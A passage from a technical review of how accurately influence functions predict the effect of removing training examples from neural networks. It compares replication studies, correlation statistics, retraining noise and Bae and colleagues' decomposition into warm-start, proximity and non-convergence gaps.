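The predictions improved with width, the opposite of the trend on Iris. But Zhang and Zhang did not use the standard influence estimate. They also trained the networks in an unusual way, updating only the first layer, using squared error, and penalizing the distance of the weights from their initial values instead of from zero.

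They analysed the standard estimate mathematically, in the limit of infinite width. There it has the same flaw as in a linear model with high leverage: it uses the network's error on the removed example before removal, when it should use the larger error after removal. Apart from a small second-order term, the estimate is too small by a fraction of at least

λ_min / (λ_min + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training examples. If the two are equal, the estimate misses at least half of the effect. As λ goes to zero, it misses nearly all of it. Zhang and Zhang also found larger errors for unusual training examples, as one would expect if leverage is the cause.

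Their analysis supports Basu and colleagues' finding that weight decay matters, but gives less support to the one on width. In linear models, leverage shrinks the estimates much more than it changes their order, but Basu and colleagues measured the order.

### Choosing the examples to test

Basu and colleagues next returned to the architecture of Koh and Liang's CNN, again with 10 percent of MNIST, 500,000 training iterations and warm starts of 30,000 iterations. For each of several test images with high losses, they removed the 100 training images with the largest influence estimates and another 100 from around the 30th percentile.

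With a weight decay of 0.001, the estimates for the most influential images correlated well with retraining, in line with the earlier result. For images at the 30th percentile, the correlations were much lower. Without weight decay, they were poor for both groups. The correlations also began to fall when weight decay exceeded 0.01.

The correlation at the 30th percentile could be low even if the errors there were no larger than elsewhere, because those images had similar estimates and a correlation depends on how widely the estimates vary compared with their errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the estimates. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.3/√(0.3² + 1²) = 0.29. The estimates could therefore be useful for finding the most influential images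 but almost useless for ranking ordinary ones. Koh and Liang's 0.86 applies only to the images with the largest estimates.

The Spearman correlation also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92, even with weight decay and the most influential training images. In a separate check on the same small dataset, Basu and colleagues used eight test images, two each from the 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of test loss, and reported a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. The estimates for this network were good overall but unreliable for some test images.

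### From LeNet to ResNet-50

The larger comparison covered six architectures and two datasets. Basu and colleagues tested the small CNN, which has about 2,600 parameters, and a 44,000-parameter version of LeNet, an early CNN. They also tested VGG13 and VGG14, which are deeper stacks of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are deeper still and have shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers. They used the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. They left the small CNN out of the CIFAR-10 tests because it classified those photographs poorly.

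The experiments used two test images for each network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. Each retraining run removed one of the 40 training images with the most influence on the test image, then continued from a warm start for 6 percent of the original training steps. Tests on the highest-loss image used weight decay of 0.001 or none, and tests on the median-loss image always used 0.001. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

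MNIST:

| Network | Highest loss, weight decay | Highest loss, no weight decay | Median loss, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.82 |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.18 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.19 |

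CIFAR-10:

| Network | Highest loss, weight decay | Highest loss, no weight decay | Median loss, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.09 |

The clearest evidence that influence functions become less accurate with depth comes from high-loss test images in networks trained with weight decay. On MNIST the Spearman correlation falls from 0.87 for the small CNN to 0.22 for ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10 it falls from 0.69 for LeNet to 0.36, without rising at any step. Basu and colleagues describe the decrease on MNIST as consistent.

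The other columns show a less regular pattern. For the high-loss image on MNIST, ResNet-18 has a higher Pearson correlation than either VGG network. For the median-loss image on MNIST, the correlations drop sharply after the small CNN and then show no trend, with Pearson values of 0.28 for LeNet and 0.29 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 without weight decay, LeNet has the lowest correlations and VGG13 the highest.

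Pearson correlations were higher for the high-loss image than for the median-loss image in 10 of the 11 comparisons with weight decay. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was 0.83 for the high-loss image and 0.28 for the median-loss image, a difference almost as large as that between LeNet and ResNet-50 on the high-loss image. Koh and Liang's choice of a misclassified image therefore probably raised the correlation they reported.

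### Uncertainty in the correlations

Each cell in these tables comes from only 40 removals. A standard way to estimate the resulting uncertainty, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* describes, is Fisher's z transformation. It converts a Pearson correlation r from N pairs into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). For VGG13 on MNIST, r = 0.34 gives z = 0.354. With 40 pairs the standard error is 1/√37 = 0.164, so the 95 percent interval for z is 0.354 ± 1.96 × 0.164, or 0.03 to 0.68. Converting the ends back into correlations gives 0.03 to 0.59.

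The same calculation for the high-loss test images, with weight decay, gives these intervals:

| Network | MNIST: Pearson correlation | MNIST: 95% interval | CIFAR-10: Pearson correlation | CIFAR-10: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.97 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.03 to 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
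| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.67 |

On MNIST, the two small networks clearly did better on this test image than VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-50. The intervals for the four larger networks overlap widely, so their order could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the difference between LeNet and ResNet-50 is hard to explain by chance, but the networks between them cannot be ranked from these data.

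These intervals are only a rough guide. The method assumes that the pairs are independent draws from a joint normal distribution, but Basu and colleagues picked the 40 training images with the largest estimates. The intervals also leave out the variation between test images. The small CNN's Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 in the earlier experiment, so a single test image is weak evidence that the estimates are less accurate for LeNet (0.51) or VGG13 (0.44).

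Variation between training runs appears smaller, at least in small networks. Basu and colleagues retrained the small CNN and LeNet on MNIST from different initial parameters and found little variance in the correlations. Across four optimizers, LeNet had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 ± 0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11. They did not report similar checks for the deeper networks in the tables.

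The Iris results are also uncertain. With 25 flowers, a correlation of 0.82 has a rough interval of 0.63 to 0.92, and a correlation of 0.56 has one of 0.21 to 0.78, so the difference between the narrow and wide networks could be chance. The evidence for an effect of weight decay is much stronger, because the intervals for the two correlations, 0.93 to 0.99 for 0.97 and 0.14 to 0.75 for 0.508, don't overlap.

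### Separating depth from other differences

Even if the decline is real, these comparisons don't show that depth causes it. The small CNN has a depth of six by Basu and colleagues' count, and LeNet normally has five layers of trained weights, but on MNIST the Spearman correlation for the high-loss image is 0.87 for the small CNN and 0.51 for LeNet. LeNet has about 17 times as many parameters, so if the architecture caused this drop, size is a more likely reason than depth. ResNet-50 has many more layers, but it also has shortcut connections and roughly 400 parameters for each MNIST training image.

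Over-parameterization does not fully explain the pattern either. Basu and colleagues suggest that estimates were better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because networks of similar depth are less over-parameterized on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and MNIST has 60,000, so a given architecture has slightly more parameters per example on CIFAR-10. Their explanation could still hold if over-parameterization means having more parameters than the task requires, because photographs are harder to classify than digits, but the experiments do not measure how many parameters each task requires.

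The effect of weight decay also varied between architectures. On CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without it, and for ResNet-18 the Spearman correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69. No single difference is clearly beyond chance, but all three go against the general advice to use weight decay. LeNet's results fit that advice, with a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with weight decay and 0.19 without. Basu and colleagues used a value of 0.001 for every architecture and acknowledge that different networks may need different values. Some of the apparent differences between architectures may therefore reflect how well that value suited each one.

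Solver error may also have lowered the correlations for the larger networks, and incomplete training may have affected some networks more than others. Wang and colleagues name incomplete training as one of the two large sources of error in influence functions. The other is the assumption that the retrained model starts from the final parameters. Basu and colleagues matched that assumption in their tests by using warm starts. They found that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and correlations, but Epifano and colleagues object that nobody had shown this for large datasets.

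### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 is a useful comparison because it changes the task but barely changes the network. Like CIFAR-10, it has 50,000 small training photographs, but in 100 classes instead of ten. Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on it from several initializations, with a weight decay of 0.0005, and tested three images with the highest losses and two near the median.

The correlations were much lower than on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In a check with eight test images, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation 0.11, compared with 0.64 and 0.42 for the same architecture on the high-loss CIFAR-10 image. Only the last layer needs more parameters for the extra classes, so depth and parameter count can't explain much of the difference. Possible reasons are the task, the weaker weight decay and the choice of test images.

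### ImageNet

The largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues trained the network to a top-5 accuracy of 92.3 percent, meaning its five best guesses included the correct class for that share of images. To speed up training, they used lower-precision arithmetic and increased the image size as training progressed.

The experiment used two randomly chosen test images, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a Gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each test image, the network was retrained 50 times, each time without one of the 50 most influential training images. Retraining started from the trained parameters and continued for two passes through the data, about 5 percent of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss were both below 0.15, a value that is indistinguishable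 from zero with 50 removals.

To check the retraining itself, they trained the original network for two more passes without removing any training images. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The loss that fell must be the kit fox's, because the Gila monster's was too small to fall that far. The 0.066 rise increased the Gila monster's loss by about 80 percent. Two extra passes can therefore change the loss on a test image considerably, even with the full training set.

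Basu and colleagues also saw high variability between retrainings, which lowers the correlations, whereas a change that is the same in every retraining would not affect them. Suppose the true effects of removing different images have a standard deviation of 0.001, and chance differences between training runs add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even perfect predictions of the true effects would then have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the measured changes (0.001/√(0.001² + 0.01²)). In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), correlations for a small network were near zero in single runs but rose when the researchers averaged over many runs.

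The ImageNet correlations therefore provide little evidence about how accurate the influence estimates were. They show that a single two-pass retraining run per removed image is too noisy to test the estimates.

The images that the formula selected do not show whether it is accurate either. For the kit fox, the most influential training images included a red wolf and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. For the Gila monster, they included a banded gecko and a fire salamander, but also a stingray and a coral fungus. Basu and colleagues warn that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful to the model. An image that looks unrelated may also still affect the prediction.

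They suggest removing groups of images at this scale, because a group should have a larger, clearer effect than a single image. In their preliminary tests with groups, the estimates on Iris were accurate for small groups but poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, the correlations across group sizes ranged from only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Removing a larger group makes the true effect easier to measure but moves the parameters farther from the point where the influence estimate is most accurate.

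## Replications that question the decline and how it was measured

Basu and colleagues' evidence that influence functions become less accurate in larger networks comes from a few test images and mostly from single training runs. Epifano and colleagues repeated part of that work with many more runs. They found that network size had no significant effect on accuracy for Iris, but that accuracy fell sharply in larger networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suspect that the fall is caused by the tests rather than the influence functions. Other replications also give reason to doubt the tests, because the measured effect of removing an example can differ almost completely between training runs.

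### Fifty runs per network on Iris

Epifano and colleagues varied depth in networks with five units per hidden layer, and width in networks with one hidden layer. They trained each network 50 times and compared the Spearman correlations using analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ more than chance would explain. Neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the correlations. They attribute the conflict with Basu and colleagues' results to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier work.

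That explanation is reasonable for width, where the earlier difference could have been chance. But the two experiments also differed in design:

| | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers removed | Largest influence estimates, at most 25 | Highest training loss, 40 |
| Layers retrained | All | Top layer only |
| Layers in the influence formula | All | Last layer only |

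Retraining only the last layer is a convex problem at every depth. With five units and three classes, this layer has 18 parameters however many layers come before it, so depth can affect the estimates only by changing the features it receives. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether influence functions fail when all the layers of a deep network can change. It is a better test of width, because a wider hidden layer adds parameters to the last layer.

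A non-significant result also doesn't show that an effect is absent. Suppose the correlations vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two averages, each over 50 runs, then has a standard error of 0.06. A fall of 0.26, which Basu and colleagues reported for width, would be clearly significant, but a fall of 0.05 could easily fail to reach significance.

Epifano and colleagues give the result as p > .05 in a figure caption and as p > 0.5 in the text, and both remain in the version published in the journal *Neural Networks*. The correct figure is probably .05. If size had no effect, each of the eight tests (width and depth for four kinds of model) would have an even chance of giving a p-value above 0.5, and the chance that all eight would do so is about 1 in 256.

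The experiment does support the earlier finding on weight decay, since influence estimates were more accurate for regularized networks. The most accurate estimates came from Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The experiment leaves unclear whether the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows with network size, as Basu and colleagues found, because Epifano and colleagues report a significant increase in the text but no difference in the figure caption.

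### The fall on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the larger datasets, Epifano and colleagues tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, with ten runs each. They removed the 40 training images with the largest estimates, positive or negative. Only the fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation between predicted and actual changes. Bayesian networks did no better than the other large models.

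This result matches Basu and colleagues' finding that estimates are poor for VGG13 on MNIST, but it is worse for LeNet, for which they found a Spearman correlation of 0.51. Epifano and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of parameters. But if the fully connected network's 128 units form a single hidden layer, it has about 102,000 parameters, more than twice as many as Basu and colleagues' LeNet, so the type of network may matter more than its size.

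Restricting the influence formula to the last layer may also have contributed. Epifano and colleagues describe top-layer retraining only for Iris. If they retrained every layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula left out changes in the earlier layers.

### Reruns of Koh and Liang's code

Two master's theses from Chalmers University of Technology report retraining experiments with Koh and Liang's released code. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén (2018), in *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models*, reran the small CNN on 5,500 MNIST images. They used the same misclassified 6 as Koh and Liang and added a correctly classified 6. For each, they removed, one at a time, the 250 training images with the highest estimates and the 250 with the lowest, which took about three days on one graphics card.

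The Pearson correlations were 0.742 for the misclassified digit and 0.805 for the correctly classified one, compared with 0.86 for 100 images in the original result. The replication therefore confirms that the estimates work for this network. It also shows that they work for a test image with a low loss, although the actual effects on that image were about a hundred times smaller.

Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén could not reproduce the result with their own implementation, with either cold or warm starts. They also trained the network on only 100 images, hoping it would converge more fully. The training loss seemed to settle, but the estimates reached about 10¹³, while the actual changes were around 0.01. They list a damping value of 0.01 for this network. With that damping and no negative curvature, the inverse Hessian can multiply a gradient by at most 100, so the huge estimates suggest that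 the damping did not remove all negative curvature or that the solver diverged.

Thörnblom (2018), in *Predicting Impact of Training Data for Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the code to a harder task. A similar small CNN was trained on 2,700 images to classify whether street photographs contained a pedestrian. For the 100 images with the largest estimates, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.02.

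The network had not finished training. Another 10,000 iterations on the full dataset lowered the loss on the test image from 0.031 to 0.019, and the loss also fell after each of the 100 removals. Thörnblom considers insufficient training a likely cause of the poor result, but an improvement common to all the retraining runs would not lower the correlation, so something else must have contributed. Chance differences between the runs may have done so, and so may the conjugate gradient solver, which reached its limit of 100 iterations without converging. The largest predicted change was 0.176, nearly six times the test image's loss before the extra training.

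### What Spearman correlation misses

Epifano and colleagues object to Spearman correlation because it can be the same for a good match and a bad one. They show plots of predicted and actual changes for Iris and for a fully connected network on MNIST. The Spearman correlation is about 0.85 in magnitude in both plots, although the predicted and actual changes agree closely apart from their scale for Iris and differ considerably for MNIST.

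Spearman correlation measures only order, so the mismatch in the MNIST plot matters only to someone who also needs the sizes of the effects. Ignoring size makes poor estimates look good, so it can't explain why correlations are low in large networks.

The opposite problem could make good estimates look poor. Suppose removing six examples has these effects:

| Example | Predicted change | Actual change |
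|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The method identifies the one example with a large effect and predicts that effect exactly. No error is larger than 0.4. But the method ranks the five small effects in reverse order, so the Spearman correlation is −0.14, while the Pearson correlation is 0.997. The estimates would still work well for finding the most influential example.

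Basu and colleagues preferred Spearman correlation because users of explanations usually want examples ranked correctly by importance. They also reported Pearson correlations, which on MNIST were also much lower for ResNet-50 than for the small CNN, so the choice of Spearman does not explain the decline they found.

### How the choice of examples changes the correlation

Researchers who can afford only a few dozen retrainings usually remove the examples with the largest estimates. As with Basu and colleagues' images at the 30th percentile, the choice affects the correlation even if the errors stay the same size. Suppose the estimates for a whole training set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each actual change equals the estimate plus an unrelated error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The expected Pearson correlation then depends on which examples are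 removed:

| Examples removed | Standard deviation of their estimates | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Largest 1 percent in absolute value | 2.91 | 0.95 |
| Highest 1 percent | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Selecting the largest values in both directions leaves only very high and very low estimates, while selecting only the highest leaves estimates that are all similar. Real influence estimates often include a few extreme values, so a group selected from one side would vary more than in this example.

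Random removals represent the whole training set more fairly, but they can make the estimates look useless for finding the most influential examples. If most examples have almost no effect, a random sample of 20 may contain none whose effect is larger than the noise in retraining. The very low correlations for neural networks in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* come from random removals, so they are not directly comparable with Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86.

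The Chalmers result for the misclassified 6 fits this explanation. Using 500 images instead of 100 adds many with smaller estimates, and the correlation was 0.742 instead of 0.86. Fisher's method gives rough 95 percent intervals of 0.70 to 0.78 and 0.80 to 0.90, so the difference is probably not due to the number of images alone. A difference in training could still explain it.

Epifano and colleagues selected Iris flowers by training loss. Examples with high loss tend to have large gradients but may have little influence on the test flower's loss. Their set of 40 therefore probably included more flowers with small effects than Basu and colleagues' set, which makes the two sets of correlations harder to compare.

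### Warm starts and the original minimum

Epifano and colleagues doubt that a warm start keeps larger networks near their original parameters. In their retraining runs, the loss on the test example settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They take the jumps as a sign that the network had left its original minimum.

The jumps are weak evidence for this, because the loss on a single badly classified image can change a lot when the parameters move only slightly. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén measured how far the parameters moved in the small CNN. The distance between the original and retrained weights was 0.0319 after a warm start and 4.491 after a cold start, about 140 times as far, so the warm start did stay close to the original parameters in this network.

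The large distance after a cold start conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and correlations. If their finding held for large networks, using warm starts would not explain the low correlations. But cold starts take a lot of computation even for moderately sized datasets, and nobody in this dispute has compared the two on a network as large as ResNet-50.

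The conflict over distances may be less serious than it seems. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move a network's weights a long way without changing its predictions, so removing a training example can affect two networks similarly even if they are far apart in weight space. A cold start that reuses the original initial parameters may also end closer to the original network than a cold start from newly drawn parameters.

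### Effects that shrink with the dataset

The third criticism, from Epifano and colleagues, is that a first-order approximation may not have enough "resolution" to predict the small effect of removing one example. Removal changes the example's weight in the training loss by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. They recommend using higher-order approximations or removing groups of examples.

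But for a given model, a first-order approximation should become more accurate as n grows. Koh and Liang's logistic regression had almost the same 1/n as a network trained on all of MNIST, and its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The size of 1/n also can't explain why the fully connected network did better than LeNet and VGG13 on the same dataset.

Small leave-one-out effects are hard to measure by retraining because the noise between runs doesn't necessarily shrink as the dataset grows. Higher-order terms would not solve this problem, but removing groups of examples could help, as could averaging many runs, though that takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed to measure one leave-one-out effect grows as 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable error. If chance differences between runs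 have a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 400 runs to bring the standard error of an average down to 0.0005. Measuring the effect of every example in a training set of size n at that precision would take about 400n runs.

### Agreement between training runs

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) measured this noise directly. The study trained a small CNN with weight decay to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images. A second task used about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from CoMNIST. The networks classified at least 95 percent of the images correctly.

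For each of 200 test images, they calculated the influence of every training image in two runs that differed in only one respect, and correlated the two sets of scores. They did this both for the LOO effects from retraining and for influence estimates with the exact inverse Hessian. The results on MNIST, with Pearson correlations first and Spearman second, were:

| Difference between the runs | LOO effects | Influence estimates |
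|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Order of the training data | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Batch size | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

On CoMNIST, all of these correlations were below 0.02. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping greatly altered the influence estimates. They inverted the Hessian exactly, so the solver did not cause this sensitivity.

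These correlations include every training image, and most images of such easily separated digits probably have almost no effect. The runs agreed somewhat better on the most influential images. On MNIST, 26 to 33 percent of the images in the top tenth by influence estimate were the same in both runs, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. For the top tenth by LOO effect, the overlap was 17 to 27 percent.

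The experiment compares runs with each other, not estimates with retraining, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy. An estimate could correctly predict how one trained network would respond to a removal even if another network would respond differently. That would be consistent with Basu and colleagues' finding that the correlation between estimates and retraining varied little across initializations in small networks. But it would make the estimates less useful, because an image that harms one network may be harmless to another, so deleting it might not help.

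K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks. One of their objections, which also applies to convex models, is that when two training examples are near-duplicates, removing either one can have almost no effect even if removing both would have a large effect. The near-zero leave-one-out value is still correct for each example alone.

They proposed averaging the scores over many training runs and tested this by comparing averages from two separate sets of 20 models. For LOO effects on MNIST, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.24 for pairs of single models to 0.60, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13. Evidently, a few large effects were repeatable, but the order of the rest was still mostly noise. Averaging did not help on CoMNIST, and the influence estimates stayed near zero on both datasets.

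Twenty models may be too few. If only 1 percent of the variation in a score is common to all runs, the average scores from two sets of 20 models should correlate at about 0.17. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the correlation between predicted and actual average effects approached 0.9 only after hundreds of runs, and the predictions came from a method that follows training step by step instead of the standard influence formula.

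## Experiments that separate the sources of disagreement

An influence estimate differs from a retraining run in several ways, so a low correlation between them doesn't show which difference is responsible. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues started with cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. In their neural networks, most of the disagreement came from the steps that replace ordinary retraining with a different procedure, and very little came from approximation. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of ordinary retraining. Other researchers dispute whether it is the right quantity to estimate.

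### From cold-start retraining to the influence estimate

As before, θ̃ stands for the parameters at which the original training stopped and λ for the damping. Each row of this table changes one thing in the row above it:

| Stage | Starts from | Minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Initial parameters | R(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) |
| Warm start | θ̃ | R(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) |
| Proximity penalty | θ̃ | R(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ̃‖² |
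| PBRF | θ̃ | (1/n) [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ̃‖² |
| Linearized PBRF | θ̃ | A quadratic simplification of the PBRF objective |
| Influence estimate | – | The same quadratic, minimized approximately by a solver |

Cold-start and warm-start retraining minimize the same loss, so they reach the same parameters if that loss has a single minimum. The loss of a network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. One training example requires a + b = 2 and another requires a = 2. Gradient descent on both examples from a = b = 0 ends at a = 2 and b = 0. Without the second example, a cold start ends at a = b = 1, the closest point to its start that fits the first example. A warm start begins at a = 2 and b = 0, which already fits the first example, so removing the second changes nothing. Bae and colleagues call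 the difference between the cold-start and warm-start results the warm-start gap.

The third stage adds the penalty that damping implies for moving away from the trained parameters, and the resulting difference is the proximity gap. Bae and colleagues compare this penalty to early stopping, because gradient descent also stays near its starting point when run for a limited number of steps.

The fourth stage deals with unfinished training. If training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, a warm start mostly continues that training, and removing the example causes only a small part of the change. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) replaces the training loss with one that the trained parameters θ̃ already minimize. The difference this replacement makes is the non-convergence gap.

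The last two stages introduce the approximations. Linearization treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, the loss as quadratic in those outputs, and the loss on the removed example as linear. The solver then finds the minimum only approximately. Bae and colleagues call the differences from these two stages "errors" and those from the first three stages "gaps", because they regard the gaps as differences between correct answers to different questions.

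### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

(1/n) [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ̃‖²

Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the model's output on example i has moved. Write y for the output at θ, ỹ for the output at θ̃, and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i as a function of the output. Then

Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(ỹ) − ∇ℓᵢ(ỹ)ᵀ(y − ỹ)

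The divergence Dᵢ is the height of the loss above its tangent at ỹ. If the loss is convex in the output, as the usual losses are, Dᵢ is zero at ỹ and never negative. For the loss ½(y − target)², Dᵢ equals ½(y − ỹ)², which doesn't depend on the target. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, minimizing Dᵢ is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. If the model gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.7 of being a 7, ordinary training keeps pushing that probability towards 1, whereas Dᵢ is smallest when the probability stays at 0.7.

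The divergences keep the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The term −(1/n) L(z, θ) raises the loss on z, which simulates removing z from the training data. The last term, which comes from damping, keeps the parameters close to θ̃.

Without the term for z, θ̃ is the only minimum of this objective, even if training never converged and the ordinary loss has many minima. The PBRF thus restores the conditions that the original derivation of the influence estimate required. At θ̃, each divergence has zero slope with respect to the output, so the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix G leaves out vanishes. The first-order change in the parameters is therefore

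(1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̃)

The influence estimate usually computed for neural networks is based on this parameter change. The estimate is a first-order approximation to the PBRF, just as it is to ordinary retraining in a convex model.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how the stages differ. Suppose training stopped early at θ̃ = 5 instead of the mean, 4, and the damping is 0.25. Removing the 10 then gives:

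| Stage | Parameter | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 2.00 | – |
| Warm start | 2.00 | 0 |
| Proximity penalty | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| PBRF | 3.75 | 1.00 |
| Linearized PBRF | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Solver stopped after one update | 4.06 | 0.06 |

The warm-start gap is zero because the loss has only one minimum. Retraining without the data point 10 moves the parameter from 5 to 2, but a third of that change would have occurred even with the point included, because training was unfinished. The PBRF moves the parameter by only 1.25, and its linearized version moves it by 1. The difference between these two values is the same leverage error that occurs in linear models.

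### The size of each gap

For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The original training took K epochs (passes through the data). The cold start ran for 1.5K epochs from the same initial parameters, with the same order of batches for the first K. The other stages that required training ran for K/2 epochs from θ̃. The influence estimates used the stochastic recursion with the Gauss-Newton matrix and, for most networks, damping of 0.001.

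Each gap is the average distance between two versions of the network's outputs on the training data. The models in the table include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or fully connected networks, and four convolutional networks. The autoencoder learns to reproduce its input images, and the transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The MNIST networks other than the autoencoder used 10 percent of the training images.

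| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
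| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every row, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors, though the proximity gap is tiny for AlexNet. The errors matter most for the transformer. On the convex logistic regressions, by contrast, all five differences rounded to zero.

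The pattern answers part of the question that Basu and colleagues' results left open. Solver error cannot explain much of the disagreement in these networks, at least when the recursion runs for 5,000 to 10,000 steps with five repeats and a tuned scaling factor.

But the table doesn't show that the approximations are accurate relative to the effect of removing one example, which may be too small to appear at three decimal places.

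The first three gaps also contain some noise from training. In ordinary retraining, each random batch pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction, even near a minimum. In the PBRF, every divergence has zero slope at θ̃, so the choice of batch matters much less. Bae and colleagues also used a learning rate one tenth as large for the PBRF and its linearized version. The non-convergence gap therefore reflects less noise and smaller steps as well as the change of objective.

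The sum of the five numbers is only an upper limit on the total disagreement, because a change at one stage can cancel part of a change at another.

### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

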